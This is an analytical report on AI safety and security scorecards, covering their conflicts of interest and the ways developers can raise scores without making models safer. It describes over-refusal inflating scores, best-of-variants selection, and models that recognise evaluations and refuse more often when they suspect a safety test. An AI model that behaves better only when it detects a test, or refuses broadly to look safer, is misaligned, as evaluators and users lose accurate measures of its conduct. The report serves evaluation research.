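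Small changes can reorder the top of the list. Claude Opus 5 rose 1.60 points, from 93.05 in late November to 94.65 in F5 Labs' early December snapshot, where only 1.56 points separated first place from fifth. Grok 4.7, which had been third with 93.31, would have dropped out of the top five even if its score had stayed the same.

### Rating the tests themselves

McGregor and colleagues developed BenchRisk, which scores how well a benchmark guards against misleading its users. They reviewed 26 AI benchmarks and collected 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 precautions. Each failure has a severity from 0 to 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1, and the risk is the product of the two. Precautions reduce the severity, the likelihood or both, and the benchmark earns points for the reduction.

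One failure is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, which lets them adjust a model until it passes. Its severity is 0.8. AILuminate restricts on-demand testing, and McGregor and colleagues estimate that this cuts the likelihood to 0.3. The risk therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and AILuminate earns 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up the points in five areas and converts each total to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means that the benchmark's creators have dealt with every known risk.

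These are the results for six of the benchmarks that deal with safety:

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Coverage | Consistency | Clarity to users | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ToxiGen | 10 | 52 | 34 | 82 | 66 | 49 |
| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
| AIRBench | 4 | 33 | 43 | 43 | 45 | 34 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 5 | 28 | 26 | 36 | 55 | 30 |
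| RealToxicityPrompts | 0 | 12 | 59 | 20 | 35 | 25 |

Most of the 26 benchmarks scored lowest on longevity, or how long a test stays useful. Academic researchers wrote most of the benchmarks and published the data so that others could repeat the work. BenchRisk therefore rewards some of the secrecy that the checklist above counts against a publisher. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a benchmark meant for research need not adopt their precautions. A buyer would do best with a test that scores well on longevity and whose publisher has let an outsider check it.

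BenchRisk's scores involve a good deal of judgement. When five of its authors separately scored BBQ, a test of social bias, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions, which is moderate agreement by the usual statistical measure. At least one BenchRisk author also helped write AILuminate, the top scorer, and at least one helped write BBQ. In future, benchmark authors are to score their own benchmarks and will not be asked for evidence.

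Self-scoring can still be useful if readers can see the answers. The paper that introduced AILuminate 1.0, *AILuminate* (2025), includes a questionnaire showing which precautions its authors had and had not taken. None of the five scorecards in the first table is among the 26 that McGregor and colleagues rated, but a buyer could send the same questions to the publisher of any of the five.

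## Who profits from the scores, and how could that bias them?

Outsiders can rarely repeat a security test, so a buyer has to trust the publisher's choice of attacks, judge and models. Those choices can affect most publishers' income. A company that sells guardrails gains customers when unprotected models look weak. A company that tests models for AI laboratories has a reason to keep those laboratories happy. A model maker that helps write a test would benefit if the test left out whatever its own models do badly.

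| Publisher or partner | Commercial interest | Bias to expect |
|---|---|---|
| F5, Cisco, Lakera | Sell products that test or protect AI systems | Low scores for unprotected models |
| Snyk | Sells software that can block risky models | Low scores, and large differences between models |
| RiskRubric's vendor partners | Sell AI security products | Low grades |
| Gray Swan | Tests and hardens models for AI developers | High scores for clients, or low scores for models it could harden |
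| Scale AI | Sells data and training to AI developers; Meta bought 49% of it in 2025 | High scores for clients, for Meta and for models trained on its data |
| NVIDIA, Microsoft | Make or sell models | Tests that leave out their models' weaknesses |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit that needs outside funding | Results that suit its funders |

### Lower scores and changed rankings

These biases would harm a buyer in different ways. Suppose that three models resist 90%, 80% and 70% of a fair set of attacks:

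| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair test | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| A guardrail seller uses harsher attacks | 75 | 65 | 55 |
| A tester favours its client, the maker of B | 90 | 92 | 70 |

In the second row, every score is 15 points too low, but the order is right. The insurer from the first section would still choose model A, though it might also buy a guardrail it doesn't need. In the third row, only one score is wrong, but that error leads the insurer to choose the wrong model. So a buyer can trust a guardrail seller's ranking more than its claims about how vulnerable models are in general.

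But harsher attacks don't always lower every score equally. CalypsoAI (2025), the startup whose ranking F5 took over, used AI agents to write attack prompts and keep revising them to find what worked best on various models. A model the agents practised on would probably lose more points than one they had never seen, even if nobody meant to single it out.

### Companies that sell protection

CalypsoAI used its leaderboard to promote its own products. It published only the ten highest-scoring models and told readers that the rest, and the attacks that worked on each model, were in its red-teaming product. In spring 2025 the company, which sells AI security, sensibly recommended additional safeguards to anyone using GPT-4o mini or Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose scores of 41 and 27 were well below what it considered acceptable.

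Commercial pressure should have pushed scores down as CalypsoAI chose new attacks, but an honest tester who kept up with new attacks would also see scores fall, so the trend can't show whether the pressure affected them. The average score fell by about 4% and then 6% in two successive updates that spring, rose by about 7% in June, and fell by 12.5% in August, after the agents had written an entire set of 10,000 prompts for the first time.

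CalypsoAI's commentary is easier to fault. The company acknowledged that its improved attacks might partly explain the 4% fall, but it didn't repeat that caveat after the 6% fall, when it concluded that developers were "favouring performance over security". It had also just added many new models, which can lower an average even if no existing model gets worse. Readers who remember the explanation better than the scores would be more worried than the evidence justified.

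On the other hand, CalypsoAI reported June's rise and welcomed it. F5 has since given several Anthropic models scores of about 98 out of 100, which are unlikely to frighten people into buying guardrails.

Cisco tests models without guardrails to get a fair baseline, but this also produces the scores that make products like its own AI Defense look most necessary. Cisco could make its scorecard more useful by adding columns that show each model's score with AI Defense running and how many harmless requests AI Defense blocks. Lakera could do the same for its own product. Buyers could then judge whether either product was worth its price.

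Snyk's score is tied most closely to a product. Customers of its Evo software can set a maximum risk score and block any model that exceeds it. Snyk therefore gains if some models look dangerous, but it would gain much less if they all did, because customers would have no use for software that blocks every model. Snyk also adds a hardening prompt before testing, which works against its commercial interest because such a prompt should make models look safer and costs a customer almost nothing.

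RiskRubric is free to use, and Harmonic Security says developers don't have to submit their models for grading. It therefore avoids the issuer-pays arrangement, in which the party being rated pays the rater. The security companies behind it can still gain customers from the scorecard. Harmonic's announcement of it ends with a sales pitch headed "Build Your AI Guardrails Now".

### Gray Swan and its clients

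Gray Swan's clients include some of the companies whose models it ranks. Its sales page *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers AI developers private red teaming and findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Gray Swan also offers to do safety training on open-weight models itself. A developer that wants a good result to cite could hire a different evaluator after a bad one.

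In Gray Swan's press release for the tracker, which IT Business Net (2026) carried as *Gray Swan Launches Frontier Hazard Tracker to Advance Independent AI Safety Measurement*, the company says that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also says that it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA. Paying for evaluations doesn't necessarily include paying to develop the benchmarks, so a reader would want to know who paid to develop those 12 and whether NVIDIA had any say over what they included.

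NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's November contest. This is limited evidence against simple favouritism. Members of the public attacked the models without knowing which was which, so Gray Swan had less influence over the result than it has over a benchmark that its own staff write and run. Gray Swan also sells safety training, so it benefits when an open-weight model does badly. The tracker also has prompt injection results for a "Gray Swan Cygnet" version of the same model, which Gray Swan had apparently hardened. If that version does better, the original's poor score will help to advertise the service.

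Another link between OpenAI and Gray Swan is Zico Kolter, a Gray Swan founder who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and went on to chair its safety and security committee. An OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Terra, was the hardest to break in the November contest, at 0.3%. The contestants didn't know they were attacking an OpenAI model, so they can't have gone easy on it out of loyalty. But Gray Swan chose the harmful requests and the rules for judging success, so its conflict policy needs to cover Kolter's two roles.

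The press release also says that five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which use Gray Swan's platform, cheated least on ordinary tasks, with rates from 0.7% to 9.5%. But the tracker lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%, so at least one of the five cheated more often than a model the press release left out. The press release also omits OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a rate of only 0.8%, so favouritism towards clients doesn't easily explain the omissions. Both missing models came out in mid-November, so most likely someone wrote the sentence before their results were in.

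Even an honest tester could give its clients higher scores. A developer that buys private tests receives transcripts of the attacks that worked and can fix the weaknesses they exposed before release. Gray Swan keeps the items in its public benchmarks secret, but it uses attacks from the same community of red-teamers in its private and public work. A client's model may therefore be better prepared for Gray Swan's style of attack than for anyone else's.

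Suppose Gray Swan gives a client's model 90 and a rival's model 80, while a tester with no clients gives the same models 84 and 80. The client's extra six points could come from favouritism or from this kind of preparation. Either way, the insurer should expect the four-point gap when attackers don't resemble Gray Swan's.

### Scale AI writes the test and trains the model

A version of Scale AI's FORTRESS test is one of the five parts of the Artificial Analysis Safety Index. FORTRESS has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. A model gets one score for risk and another for over-refusal, and lower is better on both.

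On 1 December 2026, the day the index launched, Scale AI described how it had trained several of NVIDIA's Nemotron models to be safer. For one of them, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, it used FORTRESS to measure the improvement. The training began with example answers to dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts, which Scale's own red team had written. Scale then trained the model further on preferences between better and worse replies. These are the results with the model's reasoning mode switched on:

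| Stage | FORTRESS risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8 | 8.0% |
| After training on example answers | 20.8 | No increase |
| After the later stages | 15.3 | 12.5% |

The first stage cut the risk score by 5 points without increasing refusals. The later stages cut it by another 5.5 points, but the model also refused about 22 more of the 500 harmless requests, an increase of 4.5 percentage points. Its accuracy on a graduate-level science test didn't fall. With reasoning switched off, the risk score fell from 56.4 to 38.1.

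Scale published the over-refusal figure, so it didn't hide the downside of the improvement, and it doesn't describe training on the FORTRESS prompts themselves. But Scale wrote both the training examples and the test, and its staff probably share ideas about which requests are dangerous and where a helpful answer should stop. The model may therefore have become better at recognising what Scale considers dangerous than at recognising danger in general.

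Scale says the result puts the model ahead of many leading ones on its public FORTRESS leaderboard. The leaderboard therefore advertises Scale's training, just as F5's ranking can advertise guardrails. Unlike F5, Scale benefits from high scores for the models it has trained, and this incentive affects the ranking.

The trained model would probably gain only a little in the Artificial Analysis index. Suppose that the index gives refusals two thirds of the weight and counts its five parts equally, and that the FORTRESS scores carry over exactly. The gain on the FORTRESS part would be:

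(2/3 × 10.5) − (1/3 × 4.5) = 5.5 points

Dividing by five gives 1.1 points on the whole index, which matters only when models' scores are close. Buyers can also use the index to check Scale's training. Artificial Analysis wrote one of the other parts, which tests whether a model's refusals hold up under common attack techniques. If the trained model improved a lot on FORTRESS but hardly at all on that part, buyers would know that much of its new caution was specific to Scale's test.

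Meta, which makes its own AI models, is connected to two of the index's five parts. It created CyberSecEval, a version of which is one part, and it owns 49% of Scale, which wrote another. Meta agreed in June 2025 to pay about $14 billion for that stake. Both tests are public, which makes it harder to bias them unnoticed.

### Model makers that help to write the tests

NVIDIA, Microsoft and Artificial Analysis drew up the Safety Index's list of risks with support from 24 partner organisations. These include several smaller model makers, such as AI21, Reflection and Nous Research, and sellers of AI security, such as Cisco, HiddenLayer and CrowdStrike. According to Artificial Analysis, the partners identified the harms of most concern, and the first version of the index covers only those. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the partners.

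A company with this kind of influence could argue that a category its own models handle badly wasn't ready for inclusion, which would help those models without changing anyone's score directly. AI profiling, in which a model sorts people by traits such as their apparent religion or national origin, is a category worth checking for this. The index leaves profiling for later, and when Scale tested NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on profiling requests, the model declined only 8% of them. Including profiling would presumably have lowered that model's score.

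But the rest of the evidence suggests an innocent explanation. Artificial Analysis left out several areas where it thought the right response was a matter of judgement. Profiling is clearly such an area, because recruiters have legitimate reasons to rank candidates. NVIDIA probably wasn't trying to hide the weakness either, since its list of risks includes profiling, and Scale published the 8% figure, along with an improvement to 59% after training, in a post filed under "Partnerships".

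OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which makes software that companies use to attack and test AI systems. A model maker now owns a tool that its customers may use to compare it with its rivals. Promptfoo has published much of its code, so outsiders can check whether its attacks are harder on other companies' models, but they will find it harder to learn which new attacks its staff considered and left out.

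### Has anyone shown bias?

A publisher has a conflict of interest if it could gain from a particular result, even an accurate one. Its scores are biased if they are consistently wrong in one direction. These publishers do have conflicts of interest, but so far nobody appears to have shown that any of them changed a score to please a client or sell a product, and some have published unflattering results about their partners.

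The lack of proof of bias is only limited reassurance, because few people could have found any. An outsider would need the models' raw replies, a list of the publisher's clients, and scores for the same models from a tester with different interests. But the scorecards seldom cover the same models, and most clients are undisclosed. A publisher could also favour a client through choices that are each easy to defend, such as which month to test in or which borderline replies to count as harmful.

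Until better evidence exists, a buyer can look for results that several publishers with different incentives agree on. F5 and PromptArmor sell security products and might gain from making Grok 4.5 look weak, but FAR.AI, a nonprofit, also found the model easy to attack.

### Disclosure and firewalls

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it works better with numbers. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* is a good example. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. It took no money directly from AI developers and had carried out no paid evaluations. A reader who sees Transluce compare the two companies' models knows to suspect a bias toward Anthropic, but can't work out from the percentages how many points to subtract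 from Anthropic's scores, if any.

The questions on a disclosure form also matter. Transluce follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found large gaps in the standard. One item on its checklist is whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who hopes for a job there next month, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman gives the example of an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, where one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous four years.

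AEF-1 is also weak on competitors. It forbids the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but does not explicitly ban control by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under the standard but could continue the assessment. Bak-Coleman points out that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A member with ties to a company that makes a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI evaluator could copy this by letting people with such ties help design a test but not grade the replies.

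Firewalls separate the people who decide scores from the people who sell. MSCI's *Independence and Avoidance of Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2026) bars the firm's sustainability and climate analysts from taking part in fee negotiations. A similar rule at Gray Swan or Scale would stop a salesperson from offering a better score and protect an analyst whose results annoyed a large client. It would do less about unspoken pressure, because everyone who works on the public rankings at a small company probably knows which laboratories provide its revenue.

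Software can provide another kind of firewall. Google DeepMind researchers have helped develop a way to test a model without showing its owner the questions. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* quotes them as saying ["Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts"].

According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the partners in the trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite published the method but no score. The technique stops a developer from training on the questions, but anyone involved can still keep a disappointing result private.

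### Nonprofit funding

Nonprofit evaluators have no shareholders and usually sell no guardrails, but they still need money. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes wealthy people who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, with staff moving between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that assessed oil companies. His argument is about this structure, and he doesn't claim that any particular evaluator has given a dishonest result.

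He also quotes a useful test from METR's own policy, which asks evaluators to imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment much less. A small donation from a retired engineer is harmless by this test, but the conflict is harder to dismiss when a third of an organisation's income comes from one laboratory's employees, especially when their wealth depends on that laboratory's success.

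FAR.AI's leaderboard put models from Anthropic and OpenAI far ahead of those from Google and xAI, so buyers should also ask whether its donors own shares in any of the four companies, and whether any of the four pays it for private tests. Donors who give because they fear an AI catastrophe may also be more impressed by a jailbreak that costs $58 than by a test in which nothing happened. FAR.AI's detailed account of its method offers some protection against bias, because readers can check how it arrived at such figures.

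### Outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, says that outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' claims about safety and security. Governments have begun to respond. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries of them. The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026, which is a pledge and not a law, promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

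In both cases the developer can have a lot of influence over who examines it, much as companies that issue bonds choose and pay their credit-rating agencies. This influence can bias the published results even if every auditor is honest. If a developer hires three auditors who each measure a model's resistance to attack with a typical random error of 5 points, and publishes only the best result, that result will be about 4 points too high on average. A rule that developers must publish every audit they commission would remove this advantage, though they could still favour auditors with a reputation for leniency.

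Anthropic's first choice of evaluator shows how difficult it is to make evaluation independent. It chose Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic is paying for the evaluations directly, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't yet exist.

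Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on the definition. Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it could probably lose Anthropic's business without much trouble. But AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on the day of the announcement and signed by more than 100 people, would also rule out evaluators with "other significant commercial business" with AI companies. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition.

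Anthropic has since given similar access to METR, which will publish its results, and is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Using several evaluators helps because a developer would find it harder to explain away a problem they all reported. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November and presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

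Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. That will depend largely on the contracts, as IAPS's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* notes about embedded evaluators generally. An evaluator that the developer can dismiss at will, or that needs permission to publish, has little power however good its tests are. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* proposes independent bodies whose funding the company can't withdraw and whose members it can remove only for cause. Unlike disclosure, those conditions would address evaluators' fear of losing the next contract.

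Pooled funding would also help. If every large developer paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the auditors, no developer could reward a lenient auditor with more work. Insurers fund some car crash tests, and they have reason to want accurate results because they pay for the injuries. A fund that AI developers controlled together would be less independent, since they might all prefer easy tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

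The audits also cover developers, not the companies that publish scorecards. The accord's pledge to hire auditors would not require F5 to reveal how it weights its attacks, or Gray Swan to list its clients beside their scores. The insurer can ask for both before relying on either ranking.

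## How can a developer raise its score without making its model safer?

Even a publisher with no conflicts of interest can produce misleading scores, because developers can raise a model's score without making the model safer. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart was describing statistical patterns that break down once people try to use them for control.

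Suppose a publisher tests the children's-party model from the first section with public questions about 20 card tricks. The developer could train the model to refuse those questions. The model would then score 100% and still explain any other trick.

The developer could instead train the model to recognise requests for magicians' secrets in general. This would also raise the score, but it would make the secrets safer, so aiming at a published target isn't necessarily gaming. A tester can tell the two cases apart with fresh questions from someone who hasn't seen the originals. If the model improves from 70 to 95 on the public questions and from 70 to 80 on the fresh ones, only 10 of the 25 points reflect a real improvement. A buyer can learn this without knowing what the developer intended.

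The table lists seven ways to raise a score and the evidence that each works on tests of security or refusal. None of the studies below found a developer deliberately gaming a security scorecard.

| Route | Evidence for security scores | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Training on test items or close copies | Inferred from a capability test; a related effect documented on safety tests | Private and fresh items |
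| Refusing more of everything | Documented | Report answers to harmless requests separately |
| Filtering out known attacks | Inferred | New and adaptive attacks |
| Testing many variants and publishing the best | Inferred from a capability leaderboard | Retest the chosen variant from scratch |
| Submitting a configuration customers don't get | Inferred from a capability leaderboard | Test through an ordinary customer account |
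| Changing the model after the test | Inferred; unexplained score changes documented | Repeat a short test regularly |
| Recognising the test | Documented, mostly in open-weight models | Make tests resemble ordinary use |

### Training on the test

Developers can download many of the harmful requests that scorecards use, including those in four of the five tests in the Artificial Analysis Safety Index. They can then train their models on these requests or on new ones that closely resemble them.

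The best measurement of how much a model's score gains from training on data similar to the test comes from a test of general ability. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard. They then tested it on ArenaHard, which uses similar prompts. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, not a vote by real users. That is a fair defence of Chatbot Arena, but the experiment is still relevant to security tests, because many of them also use fixed prompts and an AI judge.

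A model may not even need to see the test questions to get a better score. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) reports that models from three families scored safer on safety benchmarks after being trained on about 106 million tokens (words or parts of words) of invented documents about typical features of evaluations. Developers could produce the same effect by accident, since the web pages they train models on include plenty of writing about AI tests.

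Gray Swan's remedy is to keep its questions private. A publisher can also make its private questions last longer by asking each model fewer of them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks, using a method from school testing that chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. About ten questions were enough to reproduce a benchmark's ranking closely, with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 on three of the benchmarks. A publisher with a thousand private questions could therefore use a few for each model and then retire them. It should not reveal which questions are the most informative, because a developer could then concentrate on those.

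### Refusing more of everything

A developer can also make its model more cautious about everything, which is the best-documented way to inflate scores on refusal tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between models' scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether a model refuses harmful requests. But models that did well on either test tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77).

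An average of several tests can hide this problem. Five of the eight benchmarks in the study reward refusals of harmful requests, and only one is a test of over-refusal. Suppose that a model becomes 10 percentage points more likely to refuse the requests in all six, and its other two scores stay the same. Its plain average over the eight benchmarks changes by:

(5 × 10 − 1 × 10) ÷ 8 = 5 points

The model's score has gone up, although it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The correlations don't show that any developer did this on purpose. A developer that was just very worried about misuse would get the same increase in score.

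Counting answers to harmless requests, as the Safety Index does, reduces the reward for refusing more requests of every kind but doesn't remove it. Artificial Analysis gives refusals of harmful requests more weight because the harms in its index are so serious. If those refusals had two thirds of the weight, a model that refused 10 points more of both harmful and harmless requests would still gain 3.3 points. Only equal weights would cancel the gain. A publisher that thinks refusing harmful requests matters more can keep its weights and show the two rates side by side, so buyers can see where an improvement came from.

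### Blocking the attacks in the test

A developer that knows which attacks a scorecard uses can add a filter that recognises them. If a model resists 70 of 100 known attacks and a new filter stops 27 of the other 30, the score rises from 70 to 97. But if the filter stops only 3 of those 30 once an attacker rewords them, the model's resistance to the reworded attacks has risen only to 73.

The filter is still useful because many attackers copy what they find online. But the score of 97 is misleading if a buyer takes it as a measure of resistance to attackers who write their own material. The coding agent that Heaton described withstood an entire commissioned test and then failed against an outside researcher, which shows how much test results can differ from resistance to other attackers. Nothing suggests that its developer had tuned a filter to the test, however, so it remains an inference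 that developers raise scores this way.

Evaluators can counter this by continually changing the attacks. If FAR.AI reused the same attacks on developers who had seen its results, it would probably exaggerate their progress, but it can easily draw another thousand at random. Gray Swan collects new attacks through public contests. It has held 19 since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations. Attackers who adapt to each refusal are even harder to prepare for, because nobody knows in advance what they will write.

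### Testing many variants and publishing the best

A developer usually has several candidate versions of a new model. Testing them all and publishing only the best result inflates the score in the same way as hiring several auditors and publishing only the best report.

Suppose 20 variants are equally good and each one's score has a standard error of 2 points, which is typical of a test with about 225 independent prompts on which models score around 90%. Across many random draws of 20 errors with that spread, the largest error averages 3.7 points, so the highest-scoring variant looks about 3.7 points better than it is.

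| Variants tested | Average error in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

A few extra variants provide most of the benefit. The effect can change a ranking. If a rival's only model is truly 3 points better and takes the test once, the best of the 20 variants will still outscore it about 60% of the time. Halving the standard error would halve every number in the table.

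In practice, some variants really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the variants' true scores also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will score about 5.3 points above the average variant, and about half of that lead will be luck.

The best-known case comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by ability rather than security. Users enter a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the scores had come to influence billions of dollars of investment.

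Singh and colleagues studied data from about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. It tested another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard, for a total of 43. Google had 10 private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March, and the startup Reka had one. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. Developers did not have to publish the results of private tests.

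To see what private testing could achieve, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points for only ten variants.

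Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to users' prompts, which developers can use for training. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena had also quietly retired 205 models, although its official list named only 47. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes models and had submitted some to the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the findings. They disclosed this and said their study grew out of that experience.

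Arena disputed much of the paper. It said that any developer could test as many variants as its system had room for, that larger companies had more models to test, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It put open models' share at 40.9%. It also pointed out that the simulated gain depended on how much variation in scores Singh and colleagues had assumed. Arena calculated that a developer would gain about 11 points from 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink as new votes arrived.

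Arena is right that the size of the simulated gain depends on an assumption. Its reply about the identical copies is weaker. Arena correctly said that the gap between their scores was within the margin of error, but a developer exploits such chance differences by publishing the best of several results. The published margins imply a standard error of roughly 11 points for each copy. With that much noise, the best score among 27 identical variants would be more than 20 points too high.

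If Arena adds new votes to the old ones, the undeserved gain shrinks only gradually, and half of it remains when there are as many new votes as old. A score based only on new votes would exclude the gain from the start.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every result, including those of private variants, and set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time. They also recommended that Arena choose models for contests by a fairer method, treat open and closed models equally when retiring them, and provide a full list of retired models.

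Arena has since adopted some of this. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model that took part in private tests now has a "preliminary" score until it has received enough votes after release, and retired models go on a public list. But developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. The rules set no fixed limit on the number of variants.

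Developers can run the public tests on as many variants as they like before release, and nobody outside would know. Nobody appears to have measured how this affects scores on a security scorecard. A scorecard's publisher can protect its ranking by testing the released model with new prompts and ignoring all earlier results.

### Giving testers a different model

A developer can also submit a model that customers never get. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the public version lacked the leaderboard version's long, expressive replies full of emojis. Meta had labelled the leaderboard version experimental, but many users assumed it was the one they would get. Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests as evidence.

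When a model appears on the leaderboard before its public release, Arena now requires the developer to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. Developers must also keep a listed model available for at least 30 days.

A developer could raise its score by submitting a model with a stricter system prompt, an extra filter or more time to reason than customers get. The evidence that developers do this with security scores is indirect. Reasoning mode alone changed Grok 4.1 Fast's score by almost 45 points, so a developer could get a flattering result without a secret model. Antivirus testers have caught vendors submitting settings that ordinary customers did not have. The simplest protection is for the tester to pay for an ordinary account and use the default settings.

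That won't help if the developer changes the model the following week. It might loosen a filter after customers complain about refusals, or switch to a cheaper version under the same name. Such a change could explain the temporary drop in GPT-5.4 Nano's F5 score, but so could harder attacks.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show how a publisher could check which model is behind an online service. A 40-question test could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models in their sample. The models in the remaining 41 pairs had similar scores but still gave different results on a median of 1,052 individual questions. The researchers compared answers from 16 online services with earlier answers from known models and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind those services.

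A publisher could repeat such a check every week very cheaply. A difference would show that the model had changed, but not why. Hosting companies sometimes alter a model's behaviour by compressing it or running it on different software, for reasons unrelated to scorecards. The researchers also didn't test whether a developer could train a model to evade the check.

### When a model recognises the test

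A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. The effect would resemble Volkswagen's diesel software, which cut emissions when it detected a test, but a model can learn this behaviour in training without anyone designing it.

Researchers usually check whether a model recognizes that it is being tested by reading its written reasoning for remarks such as "this may be a test". *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, a study by the AI research company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, found such remarks in about 3% to 6% of replies on safety tests. Refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common in replies with these remarks than in the rest.

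Even if awareness caused that whole difference, it would have little effect on a total score. If the refusal rate is 18 percentage points higher in 6% of replies, the overall rate rises by about 1.1 points. At the lower end of both ranges, it rises by 0.1 points.

The effect can be larger when more replies mention a test. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found such remarks in 12.6% to 51.8% of replies, depending on the model and the test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, chose 55 requests from FORTRESS that were especially likely to prompt such remarks, and ran each one 500 times on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B:

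| What the model's reasoning mentioned | Share of replies that refused |
|---|---|
| No test | 34.7% |
| A test of its abilities | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 79.8% |
| All replies, including other mentions of tests | 44.7% |

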